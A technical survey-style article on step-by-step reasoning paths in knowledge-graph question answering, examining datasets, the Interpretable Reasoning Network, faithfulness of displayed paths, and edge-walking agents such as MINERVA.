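# Step-by-Step Reasoning Paths in Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs: What They Reveal and Where They Fall Short

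## Multi-hop questions, knowledge graphs and what a displayed path can show

A knowledge graph stores facts as a network whose nodes are entities (people, films, places, numbers) and whose edges are labelled relations between them. Freebase and Wikidata are large public examples, and older papers call them "knowledge bases". Question answering over a knowledge graph means finding the entity or entities in the graph that answer a question asked in ordinary language. Many questions, called multi-hop questions, need several facts in a row. Since the late 2010s, some neural systems for such questions have printed a relation, an entity or a whole path for each step, next to the answer. Their designers present this output as showing how the system reached its answer. Whether it does depends on the system and on what a reader takes a path to show.

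### One small graph

Each fact in the graph is a triple: a head entity, a relation and a tail entity. Zhou, Huang and Zhu (2018), in *An Interpretable Reasoning Network for Multi-Relation Question Answering*, use the question "How old is Obama's daughter?", which needs only four triples:

- (Barack Obama, Children, Malia Obama)
- (Barack Obama, Children, Sasha Obama)
- (Malia Obama, Age, 18)
- (Sasha Obama, Age, 14)

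The only entity in the question is Barack Obama, so he is the topic entity, the node where the search starts. The word "daughter" corresponds to the relation Children. Following that relation from Barack Obama to Malia and Sasha is one hop. "How old" corresponds to Age, and a second hop leads from Malia to 18 and from Sasha to 14. The question doesn't specify which daughter, so Zhou and colleagues count either number as correct.

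Children is a one-to-many relation, with one head and several tails, so the word "path" is ambiguous. The relation path Children → Age is a single list of relations, but it covers two chains of entities, one through each daughter. *Reward on Path* (2026) uses the word for a sequence of relations from the topic entity to the answers, while *ProgRAG* (2025) defines a reasoning path as a sequence of consecutive triples. The difference matters a good deal in a large graph. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which one hop from the Best Actor Oscar leads to 97 winners. A search that keeps only three of them cannot find a director who worked only with the other 94.

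Edges also have a direction. Answering "Whose daughter is Malia Obama?" requires following the Children edge backwards. The usual fix is to add a reverse relation, Children⁻¹, with the triple (Malia Obama, Children⁻¹, Barack Obama). Doing this for every fact doubles the number of triples.

A fact such as "Jeff Probst was married to Shelley Wright in 1996" connects two people and a year, so it does not fit into one triple. Lan, He and colleagues (2021) explain in *Complex Knowledge Base Question Answering* that Freebase represents it with an artificial node for the marriage, linked to both people and the year. A relation that sounds like one step in English can therefore take two edges in the graph.

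The Obama question is a path question, which has one topic entity and a single chain of relations leading to the answer. A conjunctive question has several topic entities, and its answer lies where several chains meet. "Which of Barack Obama's children is 18?" is a conjunctive question on the same graph. The relation Children leads from Barack Obama to Malia and Sasha, and Age⁻¹ leads from 18 to Malia, so Malia is the answer because both chains reach her. A display with only the edge from Barack Obama to Malia would show the correct answer but omit the condition that ruled out Sasha.

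### How earlier systems answered, and why nobody could read their steps

Semantic parsing, an older approach, translates the question into a formal query and runs it on the graph. People can read the query, but building these systems took a lot of annotation and hand-written grammar. Researchers working on neural models wanted to train on questions and answers alone, and for some years that meant giving up readable steps.

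Bordes, Weston and Chopra (2014), in *Question Answering with Subgraph Embeddings*, assigned every word, entity and relation an embedding, a list of numbers that the system learns in training. The question's vector $f(q)$ is the sum of its words' embeddings, the candidate answer's vector $g(a)$ is the sum of the embeddings of whatever describes that candidate, and the score is one dot product:

$$S(q,a) = f(q)^\top g(a)$$

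In one version, the description is a path. For the candidate Hawaii, it contains Barack Obama, the relation "place of birth", the relation "contained by" and Hawaii, but not Honolulu, the entity in between. One could print this path beside the answer, but the model does not follow it step by step. The search procedure collects the path in advance, and the model adds up its pieces, so it discards their order and has no intermediate state to inspect.

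Memory networks seem more promising because they work in rounds, called "hops", though a hop is a read of the memory and need not be a step in the graph. *Key-Value Memory Networks for Directly Reading Documents* (Miller, Fisch and colleagues, 2016) describes a version that stores each fact in a memory slot, with the head and relation as the key and the tail as the value. The network compares the question with the keys and gives each selected slot a probability. It then averages the values, weighted by those probabilities, adds the result to the question's vector, and reads the memory again. Each read therefore returns an average of many tails, and no rule makes the next read start from an entity that the last one reached. One can print the probabilities, but they do not form a path, and Zhou and colleagues found that the reads all point to the final answer and hardly ever to the entities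 on the way.

### Three datasets

Most of the evidence about displayed paths comes from MetaQA, WebQSP and Complex WebQuestions (CWQ).

| Dataset | Questions | Graph | Hops | Reference path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaQA | more than 400,000 | films; 43,000 entities, 9 relations, 135,000 triples | 1 to 3 | not in the training pairs, but recoverable from the question type |
| WebQSP | 4,737 | Freebase; one pruned version has 1.8 million entities and 5.7 million triples | 1 or 2 | yes, in an annotated query |
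| CWQ | 34,689 | Freebase | up to 4 | yes, in a query, often with branches or filters |

Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Variational Reasoning for Question Answering with Knowledge Graph*, built MetaQA from an existing set of one-hop film questions by adding templates for 21 types of two-hop question and 15 types of three-hop question. Each type is named after its path. For instance, "Who directed films for the writer of Sugar?" belongs to the type "Movie to Writer to Movie to Director". The training data pair each question with an answer but don't label the steps between them, a setting known as weak supervision. The name of the question type still gives the reference path, meaning the path that the dataset treats as correct.

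The usual score is Hits@1, the share of questions for which the top-ranked answer is correct. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a key-value memory network scored 95.8% on one-hop questions, 25.1% on two-hop questions and 10.1% on three-hop questions. They suspected that the number of relevant facts had grown too large for the network to handle.

A high score on MetaQA, though, is weaker evidence of reasoning than it seems. In each test set, about two thirds of the topic-answer entity pairs also occur in training, so a system can get many questions right by remembering pairs. The questions also vary little in wording. *UniKGQA* (2022) lists 161, 210 and 150 templates for one-, two- and three-hop questions. With 1,000 annotated examples, the method in *Domain Specific Question Answering Over Knowledge Graphs Using Logical Programming* (2023) answers the whole test set correctly. Most MetaQA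 questions have several answers, and Hits@1 gives full credit for finding one of them, as it would for "14" in the Obama example.

WebQSP consists of real questions from an earlier collection, which was gathered from Google's search suggestions. *The Value of Semantic Parse Labeling for Knowledge Base Question Answering* (Yih, Richardson and colleagues, 2016) describes how five people who knew Freebase well annotated each question with a query in SPARQL, a standard query language for graphs. For "who voiced meg on family guy?" the annotation gives the topic entity Meg Griffin, a chain of two relations from her appearance in a programme to the actor, and two constraints, that the series is Family Guy and that the performance is a voice role. The chain serves as a reference path, but without the constraints it could lead to the wrong actor. Most of the questions are short. According to *A Survey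 on Complex Question Answering over Knowledge Base* (2020), 84% of the questions in the earlier collection are simple.

CWQ is a harder version of WebQSP. Talmor and Berant (2018), in *The Web as a Knowledge-base for Answering Complex Questions*, extended WebQSP's queries automatically, generated a stilted English question from each, and paid online workers to rephrase it (some questions came out garbled). About 45% are compositions, such as "Where is the end of the river that originates in Shannon Pot?" Another 45% are conjunctions, and the rest are superlatives and comparisons. So for more than half of CWQ's questions, a single chain of relations cannot fully justify the answer. The same would be true of "How old is Obama's younger daughter?", because a path can end at 14 without showing the comparison of the two daughters' ages.

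### Five questions to ask of a displayed path

When a system answers "How old is Obama's daughter?" and prints a path beside its answer, there are at least five things to check.

1. *Is each step in the graph?* Take Barack Obama –Daughter→ Malia Obama –Age→ 18. It reads well, it fits the question, and 18 is a correct answer. But the graph has no relation called Daughter. A language model that writes relation names freely can easily produce a step like this. Strictly, the path also fails to yield the answer, because a database that ran it would return nothing.

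2. *Do the steps join up?* Take Barack Obama –Children→ Malia Obama, followed by Sasha Obama –Age→ 14. Both triples exist, the relations are the right ones in the right order, and following those relations from Barack Obama does lead to 14. Yet the second step starts at a person whom the first step, as printed, did not reach. A system that picks its best entity separately at each hop can print exactly this.

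3. *Do the steps match the question?* This one needs an extra person. Add Michelle Obama to the graph, with a Spouse edge from Barack Obama and Children edges to both daughters. Now Barack Obama –Spouse→ Michelle Obama –Children→ Sasha Obama –Age→ 14 is a connected path of real triples that ends at a correct answer. It is the path for a different question, about the daughter of Obama's wife. In this family the two questions have the same answers. In a family with stepchildren they might not.

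4. *Does following the steps yield the answer?* A system might print the path through Malia to 18 and answer 14. Every step is fine and the grader marks the answer correct, but the path leads somewhere else. It is hard to make this failure occur alone, since an answer that is not at the end of the path probably came from elsewhere. A cleaner case is a graph with an out-of-date age for Malia, say 17. A system that walks the path and returns 17 has followed it perfectly and still misses the answer in the dataset.

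5. *Did the system's answer depend on the steps?* Let the path be Barack Obama –Children→ Malia Obama –Age→ 18 and the answer 18. All four earlier checks succeed. But the system may have memorised "18" for this question in training, with a separate component looking up a connecting path afterwards. On the screen this is identical to a system that walked the edges.

A path that fails the third check but still reaches the right answer is a spurious path. Spurious paths arise because different relations can lead to the same answers, so answers alone don't reliably show which relation is correct. Yih and colleagues trained the same question-answering system twice, once on answers only and once with the annotated queries as well. Adding the queries raised average F1, which combines the share of returned answers that are right with the share of right answers that are returned, from 66.8% to 71.7%.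 The version trained only on answers often confused the right relations with related ones. For a question about songs that Justin Bieber wrote, for example, it used the relation for an artist's tracks instead of the one for a composer's compositions, and many songs can be reached through either.

The definition of a path can include some of the checks. In *ProgRAG*, a sequence counts as a reasoning path only if each triple is in the graph and starts at the entity where the previous one ended. *Ontology-Guided Evidence Path Inference for Multi-hop Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (2026) also requires the path to end at a candidate answer. No definition can guarantee that the system's answer depends on the path, because that is determined by how the system works. A system can be designed to guarantee part of this dependence. If a program runs a relation path as a query and returns the result,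 the answer has no other source, but this doesn't explain why the system chose that relation path.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

A displayed path can look good even if the system did not use it. For explanations in general, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. An explanation can have either property without the other. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome there, because the judge will rely on it.

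Two of their recommendations apply to displayed paths. Human ratings of an explanation measure plausibility, since people who could already tell how the model worked would not need the explanation. Comparison with human-provided labels, such as reference paths, has the same limit, because the labels record what people think the model should do. If a system's intermediate predictions agree with the reference path 95% of the time, that is good evidence that its steps match the question, but little evidence that its answers depend on those steps. The comparison is still useful, because frequent disagreement is a reason to look for spurious paths and agreement at least rules out some crude failures.

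Jacovi and Goldberg also treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs testing like any other, even when a model was designed to be interpretable. Their example is attention, the weights a network uses to combine parts of its input. Researchers treated these weights as explanations until later experiments cast doubt on their faithfulness.

One test, called erasure, is to remove the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important and see whether the output changes. On the small graph, we could change Malia's age to 25 and ask again. If the system had used that triple to answer 18, it should no longer give that answer. The reverse test is to supply only the marked parts and check whether the answer stays the same. Asking the system what it used is a much weaker test, because the reply is another output whose accuracy also needs checking. *Learning Efficient and Generalizable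 Graph Retriever for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering*, from 2025, includes a prompt in which a language model answers from supplied paths and then states, yes or no, whether it used them.

Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful, since an explanation simplifies and must leave something out. They want faithfulness judged by degree, for particular models and inputs. This seems right for displayed paths, because a system might follow its path on two-hop questions but fall back on memory on three-hop ones.

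Authors in this literature often use "faithful" in a weaker sense. Yih and colleagues write of answers that are "faithful to the knowledge base", which concerns the answers and the graph, not a model's inner workings. Several later papers on language models call a path faithful if every step exists in the graph. By that standard, the detour through Michelle Obama is faithful, and so is a path that a component looked up after the system had determined its answer.

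Liu and colleagues use the word in a sense somewhere in between. They point out that Hits@1 and F1 cannot distinguish an answer found in the graph from one that a language model recalled. Their proposed score, the Knowledge-Grounded Rate, grades each answer by whether it came fully from the graph, partly from it, or entirely from the model's memory. This is more informative than checking that a path exists. In their system, which runs relation chains as queries, the score gives some evidence of where the answer came from, but not of whether the chains were the right ones for the question.

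## The Interpretable Reasoning Network: a relation and an entity at every hop

Zhou and colleagues presented the Interpretable Reasoning Network (IRN) in 2018 as a neural network that answers multi-hop questions and shows its steps, outputting a relation and an entity at every hop. For "How old is Obama's daughter?" the ideal output is Children, Malia Obama, Age, 18. Although this looks like a walk along two edges, IRN doesn't look up any edges when it answers a question. The relations feed into the answer, but the printed entities have no effect on it.

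The design follows a pattern that Lan and colleagues describe in their survey, in which a network passes through a series of internal states and takes its answer from the last one. The earlier states can yield relations or entities that people can read.

### One question through the equations

To answer "How old is Obama's daughter?", IRN maintains two 50-dimensional vectors. The question vector $q$ starts as the sum of the embeddings of the question's words and represents what is left to analyse. The state vector $s$ starts as the embedding of the topic entity, Barack Obama, and represents how far the reasoning has got. Each relation $r_j$ also has an embedding, which the learned matrices $M_{rq}$ and $M_{rs}$ map into the question space and the state space, respectively.

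At hop $h$, IRN scores every relation in the graph against both vectors and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$g_j^h = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left((M_{rq}\, r_j)^\top q^{h-1} + (M_{rs}\, r_j)^\top s^{h-1}\right)$$

After successful training, the relation Children should get a high probability at the first hop because its translated embedding lies close to the embedding of "daughter". IRN prints the relation with the highest probability.

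The network itself doesn't use only that relation. It uses a blend of all of them, weighted by their probabilities:

$$\hat r^h = \sum_j g_j^h\, r_j$$

If Children gets 0.9 and Spouse 0.1, the blend is nine parts Children to one part Spouse, though a reader sees only "Children". IRN then subtracts the blend from the question and adds it to the state:

$$q^h = q^{h-1} - M_{rq}\,\hat r^h \qquad\qquad s^h = s^{h-1} + M_{rs}\,\hat r^h$$

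The subtraction is meant to remove "daughter" from the question, so that "how old" dominates the second hop and Age wins.

To get an entity, IRN translates the state with a third matrix, $M_{se}$, and compares the result with the embedding $e_j$ of every entity in the graph:

$$o_j^h = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(e_j^\top M_{se}\, s^h\right)$$

At each hop, IRN prints the entity with the highest probability next to the relation. After the first hop this might be Malia Obama, and after the second it should be one of the two ages. IRN doesn't use the printed entity in any later step. The second hop starts from $q^1$ and $s^1$, which IRN computes before it selects Malia.

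IRN stops when it predicts an extra relation called Terminal. For the paper's example question, "What does John Hays Hammond's kid do for a living?", it assigns most of the probability to Children, then to Profession, then to Terminal. It is unclear how reliably this works on questions of varying length. IRN scored 90.7% on a mixture of one- and two-hop football questions. *UHop* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2019) reports only 53.6% for IRN on a mixture of two- and three-hop questions about people, but that test used the code Zhou's group had put online, which its maintainers said was not the version in the IRN paper.

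IRN's training questions come with complete reference paths. Writing $r_h$ and $e_h$ for the labelled relation and entity at hop $h$, the loss for one question is

$$L = -\sum_h \left(\ln g^h_{r_h} + \lambda \ln o^h_{e_h}\right)$$

so IRN pays a penalty whenever it gives a labelled relation or entity a low probability. Zhou and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1. They also trained a version, IRN-weak, on questions and answers alone, by dropping every term except the one for the final entity. In IRN-weak, no term in the question loss rewards the network for giving Children, rather than some other relation, the highest probability at the first hop.

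IRN also trains on the graph's triples. For (Barack Obama, Children, Malia Obama), this auxiliary training adjusts the embeddings so that Obama's vector plus the vector for Children is close to Malia's. The triples and the labelled paths both shape the embeddings during training, but IRN uses only the embeddings and matrices to answer a question.

### PathQuestion and WorldCup2014

Few datasets in 2018 had path labels, so Zhou and colleagues made their own, PathQuestion. They started from a subset of Freebase with 13 relations, mostly about people, such as Parents, Spouse and Profession. They extracted two-hop and three-hop paths and turned each into a question with templates like "What is the [relation 2] of [topic entity]'s [relation 1]?" They varied the wording with synonyms and with phrasings from collections of real questions. This produced 1,908 two-hop questions (PQ-2H) and 5,198 three-hop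 questions (PQ-3H). A harder companion dataset, PathQuestion-Large, has 364 relations but only 1,594 two-hop and 1,031 three-hop questions (PQL-2H and PQL-3H).

Hernandez, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmark Graph Construction Shapes Multi-Hop KG Navigation*, found that many reference paths in these datasets double back on themselves. For example, the answer to "Who is the child of Shah Shuja's parent?" is Shah Shuja. In PQ-3H, 46.5% of paths return at some point to the entity they left two steps earlier, and in PQL-3H 83.2% do. For 38% of PQL-3H questions, the topic entity is itself an accepted answer, so a program could get those questions right just by repeating the name in the question.

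The graphs are also small. The one released for PathQuestion has 3,377 triples, cut from a source graph of 375,444. On the cut-down graph for PathQuestion-Large, a random walk that ignored the question ended at an accepted answer 54.1% of the time, compared with 7.8% on the source graph. Accepted answers are therefore easy to reach by chance on the cut-down graph, although PathQuestion-Large was meant to be the harder dataset and may still be harder for a system that learns relation names from few examples.

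Some questions don't match their reference paths. The path for "The sex of Claudius's husband?" goes from Claudius through Spouse to Aelia Paetina, then through Gender to "female". PathQuestion's templates treat "husband" and "wife" as synonyms for the same relation, so a system can match the reference path and still misread the English.

Zhou's group used the WorldCup2014 dataset from *Gaussian Attention Model and Its Application to Knowledge Base Embedding* (Zhang, Winn and Tomioka, 2016). Its graph covers the 736 players at the 2014 World Cup, with their clubs, countries, positions, ages and shirt numbers. Some questions take one hop ("which club does Alan Pulido play for?") and some take two. Others are conjunctive, such as "who plays forward for FC Barcelona?", and for these Zhou's group combined several IRNs.

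### Answer accuracy

The main baseline was the key-value memory network of Miller and colleagues. It also benefited indirectly from the path labels, because the experimenters used the labelled paths to select the triples in its memory. An answer counts as correct here if it matches any of the accepted answers.

| Dataset | IRN | Key-value memory network | IRN-weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| PQ-2H | 96.0% | 93.7% | 91.9% |
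| PQ-3H | 87.7% | 87.9% | 83.3% |
| PQL-2H | 72.5% | 72.2% | 63.0% |
| PQL-3H | 71.0% | 67.4% | 61.8% |
| WorldCup2014, one hop | 84.3% | 87.0% | 74.9% |
| WorldCup2014, two hops | 98.1% | 92.8% | 92.1% |
| WorldCup2014, conjunctive | 91.0% | 78.8% | 83.7% |

Zhou and colleagues' figures don't quite support their claim that IRN beats the baselines on one-, two- and three-hop questions. The memory network is slightly ahead on PQ-3H and clearly ahead on one-hop football questions. IRN's lead on PQL-2H is only 0.3 percentage points, or half a question in a test set of about 160, though the figure is an average over five runs. Overall, IRN was about as accurate as the memory network on paths and better on conjunctions, which was a good result for a system that also prints its steps.

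The hop-by-hop design seems to help even without path labels. IRN-weak, which is trained without them, scored 83.3% on PQ-3H, compared with 50.6% for the subgraph embedding model of Bordes and colleagues. Training with path labels added another 4.4 points.

Systems that take their candidate relations from the graph did much better. Chen and colleagues tested two existing models that score the question against relation paths leaving the topic entity. The models found the right path for 99.6% and 99.8% of PQ-3H questions. These figures aren't quite comparable with the earlier results, because Chen and colleagues assumed that the right path leads to the right answer. They also cautioned that questions generated from templates can have patterns that are easy to learn.

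Other researchers have reported lower scores for IRN. The leaderboard page *PathQuestion* lists 78.3% on PQ-2H and 74.3% on PQ-3H from a 2022 paper by AlAgha. It also lists 91.9% and 83.3% from another paper. These match the figures for IRN-weak, the version without path labels, so at least some later comparisons appear to use that version.

### Accuracy hop by hop

Zhou and colleagues tested the printed steps by comparing the top relation and top entity at each hop with the reference path, counting only exact matches.

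| Dataset | Relation 1 | Entity 1 | Relation 2 | Entity 2 | Relation 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PQ-2H | 100% | 95.7% | 100% | – | – | 93.4% |
| PQ-3H | 100% | 88.3% | 100% | 77.2% | 100% | 73.8% |
| PQL-2H | 96.8% | 72.2% | 83.6% | – | – | 67.3% |
| PQL-3H | 80.8% | 72.1% | 70.2% | 72.1% | 68.3% | 60.8% |
| WorldCup2014, two hops | 100% | 53.1% | 100% | – | – | 52.8% |

The memory network does not output relations. On PQ-3H, its first entity matched in 0.3% of cases and its second in 0.1%, though its final answer matched slightly more often than IRN's (77.4% against 73.8%).

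This comparison favors IRN, which was trained to output the labelled relation and entity at each hop, while the memory network was not trained to produce intermediate entities. IRN-weak would have been the more interesting comparison because it has IRN's structure without the labels, but the paper gives no hop-by-hop figures for it. The table therefore shows that a network can learn to output path labels it was trained on, but not that the architecture itself produces readable steps.

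Exact matching can count valid answers as wrong, which explains the strange football results. IRN's final answer matched the label in only 52.8% of two-hop football questions, but 98.1% of its answers were acceptable. WorldCup2014 has two kinds of two-hop question. One asks for the country where a player's club is based, and its path is unique. The other asks for a club that has a player from a given country, such as Australia. Each squad had 23 players, so 23 entities are equally valid at the first hop, but the label includes only one of them.

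There are 1,472 two-hop questions, exactly twice the number of players, which suggests one question of each kind per player. If IRN always found the unique club and picked the labelled squad member one time in 23, it would score about 52% on the first entity. The reported score is 53.1%, so nearly all of the apparent error could come from IRN picking valid players other than the labelled one.

The scoring also treats each hop separately, so it doesn't measure how often the printed steps fail to form a connected path. For example, the first hop might give an Australian player and the second a team-mate's club.

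### Reading, diagnosing and correcting the steps

Zhou and colleagues claim three practical gains from the design, and the evidence for them is uneven.

One benefit of the network is that people can see a path. Besides the hop-by-hop scores, the paper translates relation embeddings into the question's space and lists the nearest words. For Profession these are "profession", "do", "working" and "occupation", and for Place of Birth they are "hometown", "born", "city" and "birthplace". This is decent evidence that the relation scores respond to the right words. But the link between words and a relation is weak when no training questions involve that relation. When the experimenters removed all training questions involving Cause of Death, Gender or Profession, accuracy on the PQ-2H test fell to 55%, about the same as for the memory networks.

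Another claimed benefit is that the path helps diagnose failures. IRN gave a wrong answer to "Where did the child of Joseph P Kennedy Sr die?" At the first hop it printed Rosemary Kennedy, who is one of his children, but the graph has no place of death for her. The reference path goes through a child whose place of death is in the graph. The natural explanation is that IRN's path reached Rosemary and could not continue to a place of death.

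That explanation can't be literally true of IRN. The second hop didn't start from Rosemary Kennedy, and IRN would have given the same answer if it had never printed her name. Her name does show that the state vector after one hop scored higher with her embedding than with her sibling's. The position of that vector may also be why the final answer was wrong. The printed entity is therefore a useful symptom, but a developer who mistakes it for the cause may try the wrong fix, such as adding Rosemary's place of death to the graph and expecting IRN to find it without retraining.

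The last claimed gain, correction by hand, has better evidence. The experimenters replaced the blended vector at every hop with the embedding of the true relation, in both the question update and the state update. Accuracy rose on all four sets:

| Dataset | IRN's own blends | True relations substituted |
|---|---|---|
| PQ-2H | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| PQ-3H | 87.7% | 90.0% |
| PQL-2H | 72.5% | 75.5% |
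| PQL-3H | 71.0% | 74.4% |

Changing the relation vectors changes the answers, which shows that the answers depend on them. Agreement with a reference path could not show this, and many later systems offer less than this intervention does. But the intervention covers only relations. A user who saw "Rosemary Kennedy" and wanted to enter her sibling's name instead could not do so, because no later step takes an entity as input. The experimenters also corrected every hop using the labels, so the gains are weak evidence of what a person could achieve by finding and fixing one bad step.

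### Why this is not edge-by-edge reasoning

Following edges has a simple definition. Guu, Miller and Liang (2015), in *Traversing Knowledge Graphs in Vector Space*, write the answer to a path question as a set that grows out of the topic entity. Let $A_0$ contain only the topic entity, and let $G$ be the set of triples. Then

$$A_h = \{\,t : (s, r_h, t) \in G \text{ for some } s \in A_{h-1}\,\}$$

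For the Obama question, $A_1$ is {Malia, Sasha} and $A_2$ is {18, 14}. Each member of a set is reached by a triple that starts at a member of the previous set. IRN instead picks each entity from the whole graph by vector similarity. Its equations contain nothing that corresponds to $G$, so it can pick an entity with no edge to the previous one.

Guu's group proposed adding relation vectors as a "soft" version of traversal, and IRN works in much the same way. The trouble is that vector addition always gives one point, whereas a one-to-many relation needs a set. A toy example shows what can go wrong. Use two numbers per embedding, ignore the matrices, and choose whichever entity is nearest:

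- Barack Obama is at (0, 0).
- Malia is at (2, 1) and Sasha at (2, −1).
- The ages 18, 14 and 16 are at (4, 1), (4, −1) and (4, 0).

If the vector for Age is (2, 0), then Malia plus Age is exactly 18, and Sasha plus Age is exactly 14. No single vector for Children can lead exactly to both daughters, because it would have to be (2, 1) for one and (2, −1) for the other. The best compromise is the average of the two, (2, 0).

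To answer the question, the system first adds Children to Obama and gets (2, 0). This point is at distance 1 from both daughters, so the system prints one of them more or less arbitrarily. Adding Age gives (4, 0), which is at distance 1 from both 18 and 14 but exactly matches the position of 16, so the system prints Children, Malia Obama, Age, 16. Both relations and the intermediate entity are right, but nobody in the family is 16, a mistake that a system following edges could not have made.

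IRN scores entities with a dot product instead of a distance, and its 50 dimensions give it far more room to separate wrong entities from correct ones. Training on whole questions also raises the scores of accepted answers. The method therefore risks this error, but only experiments can show how often it happens. Guu and colleagues say that vectors cannot represent all sets perfectly. They tested an additive model on the 75,043-entity Freebase subset from which PathQuestion's smaller graph comes, and supplied the correct relations. Even after training on paths, the model ranked the correct answer in the top ten only 50.5% of the time, though the training graph was missing edges in some of these cases.

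The football data show the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues, who built WorldCup2014, measured the share of accepted answers that ranked above every wrong one. For questions like "name a soccer club that has a player from Australia?", an additive model ranked 33.7% of the accepted clubs this high. A version that gave each relation a learned spread as well as a direction was meant to handle one-to-many relations better, but it scored only 19.6% on these questions. Supplying the correct relations showed that the embedding itself was at fault. IRN's 98.1% on two-hop football questions comes from a much easier test, which only requires one acceptable club to rank first.

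Addition also ignores order. "The parent of Ann's spouse" and "the spouse of Ann's parent" normally have different answers. But if IRN put all its weight on the right relation at each hop, both questions would end in the same state, Ann's embedding plus the vectors for Spouse and Parents, and IRN would have to give them the same answer. It can distinguish them only if its blends contain something besides the top relation. Zhang's group noted a similar limit in their own model.

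*Theseus in the Graph* (Hernandez, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) obscures this by listing IRN among path-based systems, next to an agent that does walk along edges. The PathQuestion audit, which came out a month later from largely the same researchers, is more exact. It notes that IRN does not walk from entity to entity, because its predicted entities never become positions in the graph whose outgoing edges limit the next choice.

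### Signs of this in the published figures

IRN's equations show that it doesn't follow edges. How much this matters in practice is less certain, but the published figures give some clues. The inferences in this part go beyond what Zhou's group claimed.

On PQ-3H, IRN's top relation was right at every hop, but its entity accuracy fell from 88.3% to 77.2% to 73.8%. Exact matching explains some of this drop, as it does for the football questions. But even with the true relation substituted at all three hops, IRN answered only 90% of PQ-3H correctly, and exact matching can't explain those errors because this test counts any accepted answer. Following the true relations through the graph would reach an accepted answer nearly every time, since the questions were made from paths in that graph. The remaining 10% of errors must come from the step where IRN computes entities from relations, which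 it does with vector arithmetic instead of looking up edges.

The relation-path models that Chen's group tested are consistent with this. They found the right relation path for over 99% of PQ-3H questions, and IRN's relations were just as accurate. Following a relation path through the graph to an answer loses almost no accuracy, but IRN's answers are about 12 points less accurate than its relations.

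Replacing the top relations on PQ-3H with the correct ones raised accuracy by 2.3 points, or about 12 of 520 test questions, even though the hop-by-hop figures indicate that the top relations were already all correct. This is probably because the model blends relations at each hop. Substitution removed the small contributions of the other relations, which had been enough to change the answer to some questions. A reader who saw the right relation at every hop could not have known this. The effect is small, and the hop-by-hop figures may come from a different training run, so the result deserves only moderate weight.

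On PQL-3H, by contrast, the relations seem to matter less than one would expect. IRN's top relation was wrong in 19% to 32% of cases, depending on the hop, but correcting all of these errors added only 3.4 points. About a quarter of the answers were still wrong, so choosing relations was not the main bottleneck.

IRN also got the second entity right more often (72.1%) than the second relation (70.2%) on PQL-3H. In at least 1.9% of questions, it therefore printed the labelled entity after a relation that was not the labelled one. Two features of the dataset could explain this even if the entity does follow from the printed relation. Hernandez and colleagues found that several distinct relations in PathQuestion-Large share one English name. "Releases", for instance, can refer to an album, a record label or a recording, so a system can pick the wrong relation and still reach the right entity.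 Many paths also double back, so the second entity is often the topic entity, which was in the state from the start.

Questions that follow a relation and then its inverse are probably easier for IRN in general. The auxiliary training pushes the vector for Children towards the opposite of the vector for Parents, since one relation undoes the other. Adding both brings the state back to about where it began, at Shah Shuja, who is the expected answer to the question about his parent's child. Following the edges in the source graph would also turn up his brothers, including Aurangzeb. Guu and colleagues warn that a relation and its inverse don't necessarily cancel out when several entities share the same tail, but a system that treats them as cancelling out often gives the answer PathQuestion counts as correct.

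### When edges are missing

A good reply to this criticism is that real graphs are incomplete. A system that follows edges can't use a missing one, but a vector may still land near the right entity. Guu's group gave the example of Tad Lincoln, whose ethnicity was missing from Freebase but could be inferred from his parents'. Zhou and colleagues tested the idea by removing half the triples from the PQ-2H graph. IRN's accuracy fell by 2.3 points, from 96.0% to 93.7%, while the key-value memory network's fell by 3.5 points.

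This is an advantage for users who only want answers. If the triples were removed at random, only about a quarter of the two-hop reference paths would have survived intact, so a method that only followed existing edges would have failed on most questions. But the result is less reassuring for users who want to read the path, because IRN must have printed many steps that were no longer in its graph, and its output would not have shown which ones they were.

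It is also unclear where the missing facts came from. IRN may have inferred them from the remaining triples, as the paper suggests, but it also trains on the labelled paths, which can contain the deleted triples. Hernandez and colleagues found that PQ-2H's 1,908 questions are rewordings of only 611 underlying problems. Unless Zhou's group kept rewordings of the same problem together when they divided the data, many test questions had a near-copy in the training set, complete with its path. The memory network's accuracy also fell only slightly when half of its facts were removed, which also suggests that the missing facts came from training.

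Deleting edges before training therefore can't separate inference from memory. Deleting them after training wouldn't test IRN, because its answers would stay the same. An erasure test is informative only for systems that read the graph when they answer.

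## Agents that walk along edges, and a human audit of their paths

A system can avoid IRN's gap between printed entities and real edges by moving only along edges. It starts at the topic entity, picks one of the edges that leave it, moves to the other end and picks again. After a fixed number of steps, it returns the entity it has reached as its answer. *Go for a Walk and Arrive at the Answer* (Das, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2017) describes a well-known system of this kind, MINERVA. It is a reinforcement learning agent, a program that improves by trying actions and receiving rewards. The paths of such an agent always exist in the graph, but they can still be poor reasons for the answer.

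### How MINERVA walks

MINERVA was designed for queries, which are simpler than questions in English. A query consists of an entity and a relation, and its answer is the entity at the other end of that relation, as in (Malala Yousafzai, SharesNobelPrizeWith, ?). The graph does not contain the triple that answers this query, so MINERVA has to reach the answer through other edges. WonAward leads from Malala to the Nobel Peace Prize 2014, and AwardedTo leads from the prize to Kailash Satyarthi.

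At step $t$, the agent has access to the query relation $r_q$, the entity $e_t$ where it stands, and a vector $h_t$ in which a recurrent network summarises the path so far. It does not have access to the answer. Its possible actions are the edges that leave $e_t$, plus one that stays put, so that it can stop early. The graph includes the reverse of every edge, which lets the agent turn back. The agent chooses an edge with these probabilities:

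$$\pi_t = \mathrm{softmax}\big(A_t\, W_2\, \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1[h_t; e_t; r_q])\big)$$

$W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned matrices, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrix $A_t$ has one row for each available edge, made of the embeddings of the edge's relation and the entity it leads to. An entity with no edge from $e_t$ has no row, so the agent cannot move there. IRN, by contrast, compares its state with every entity in the graph.

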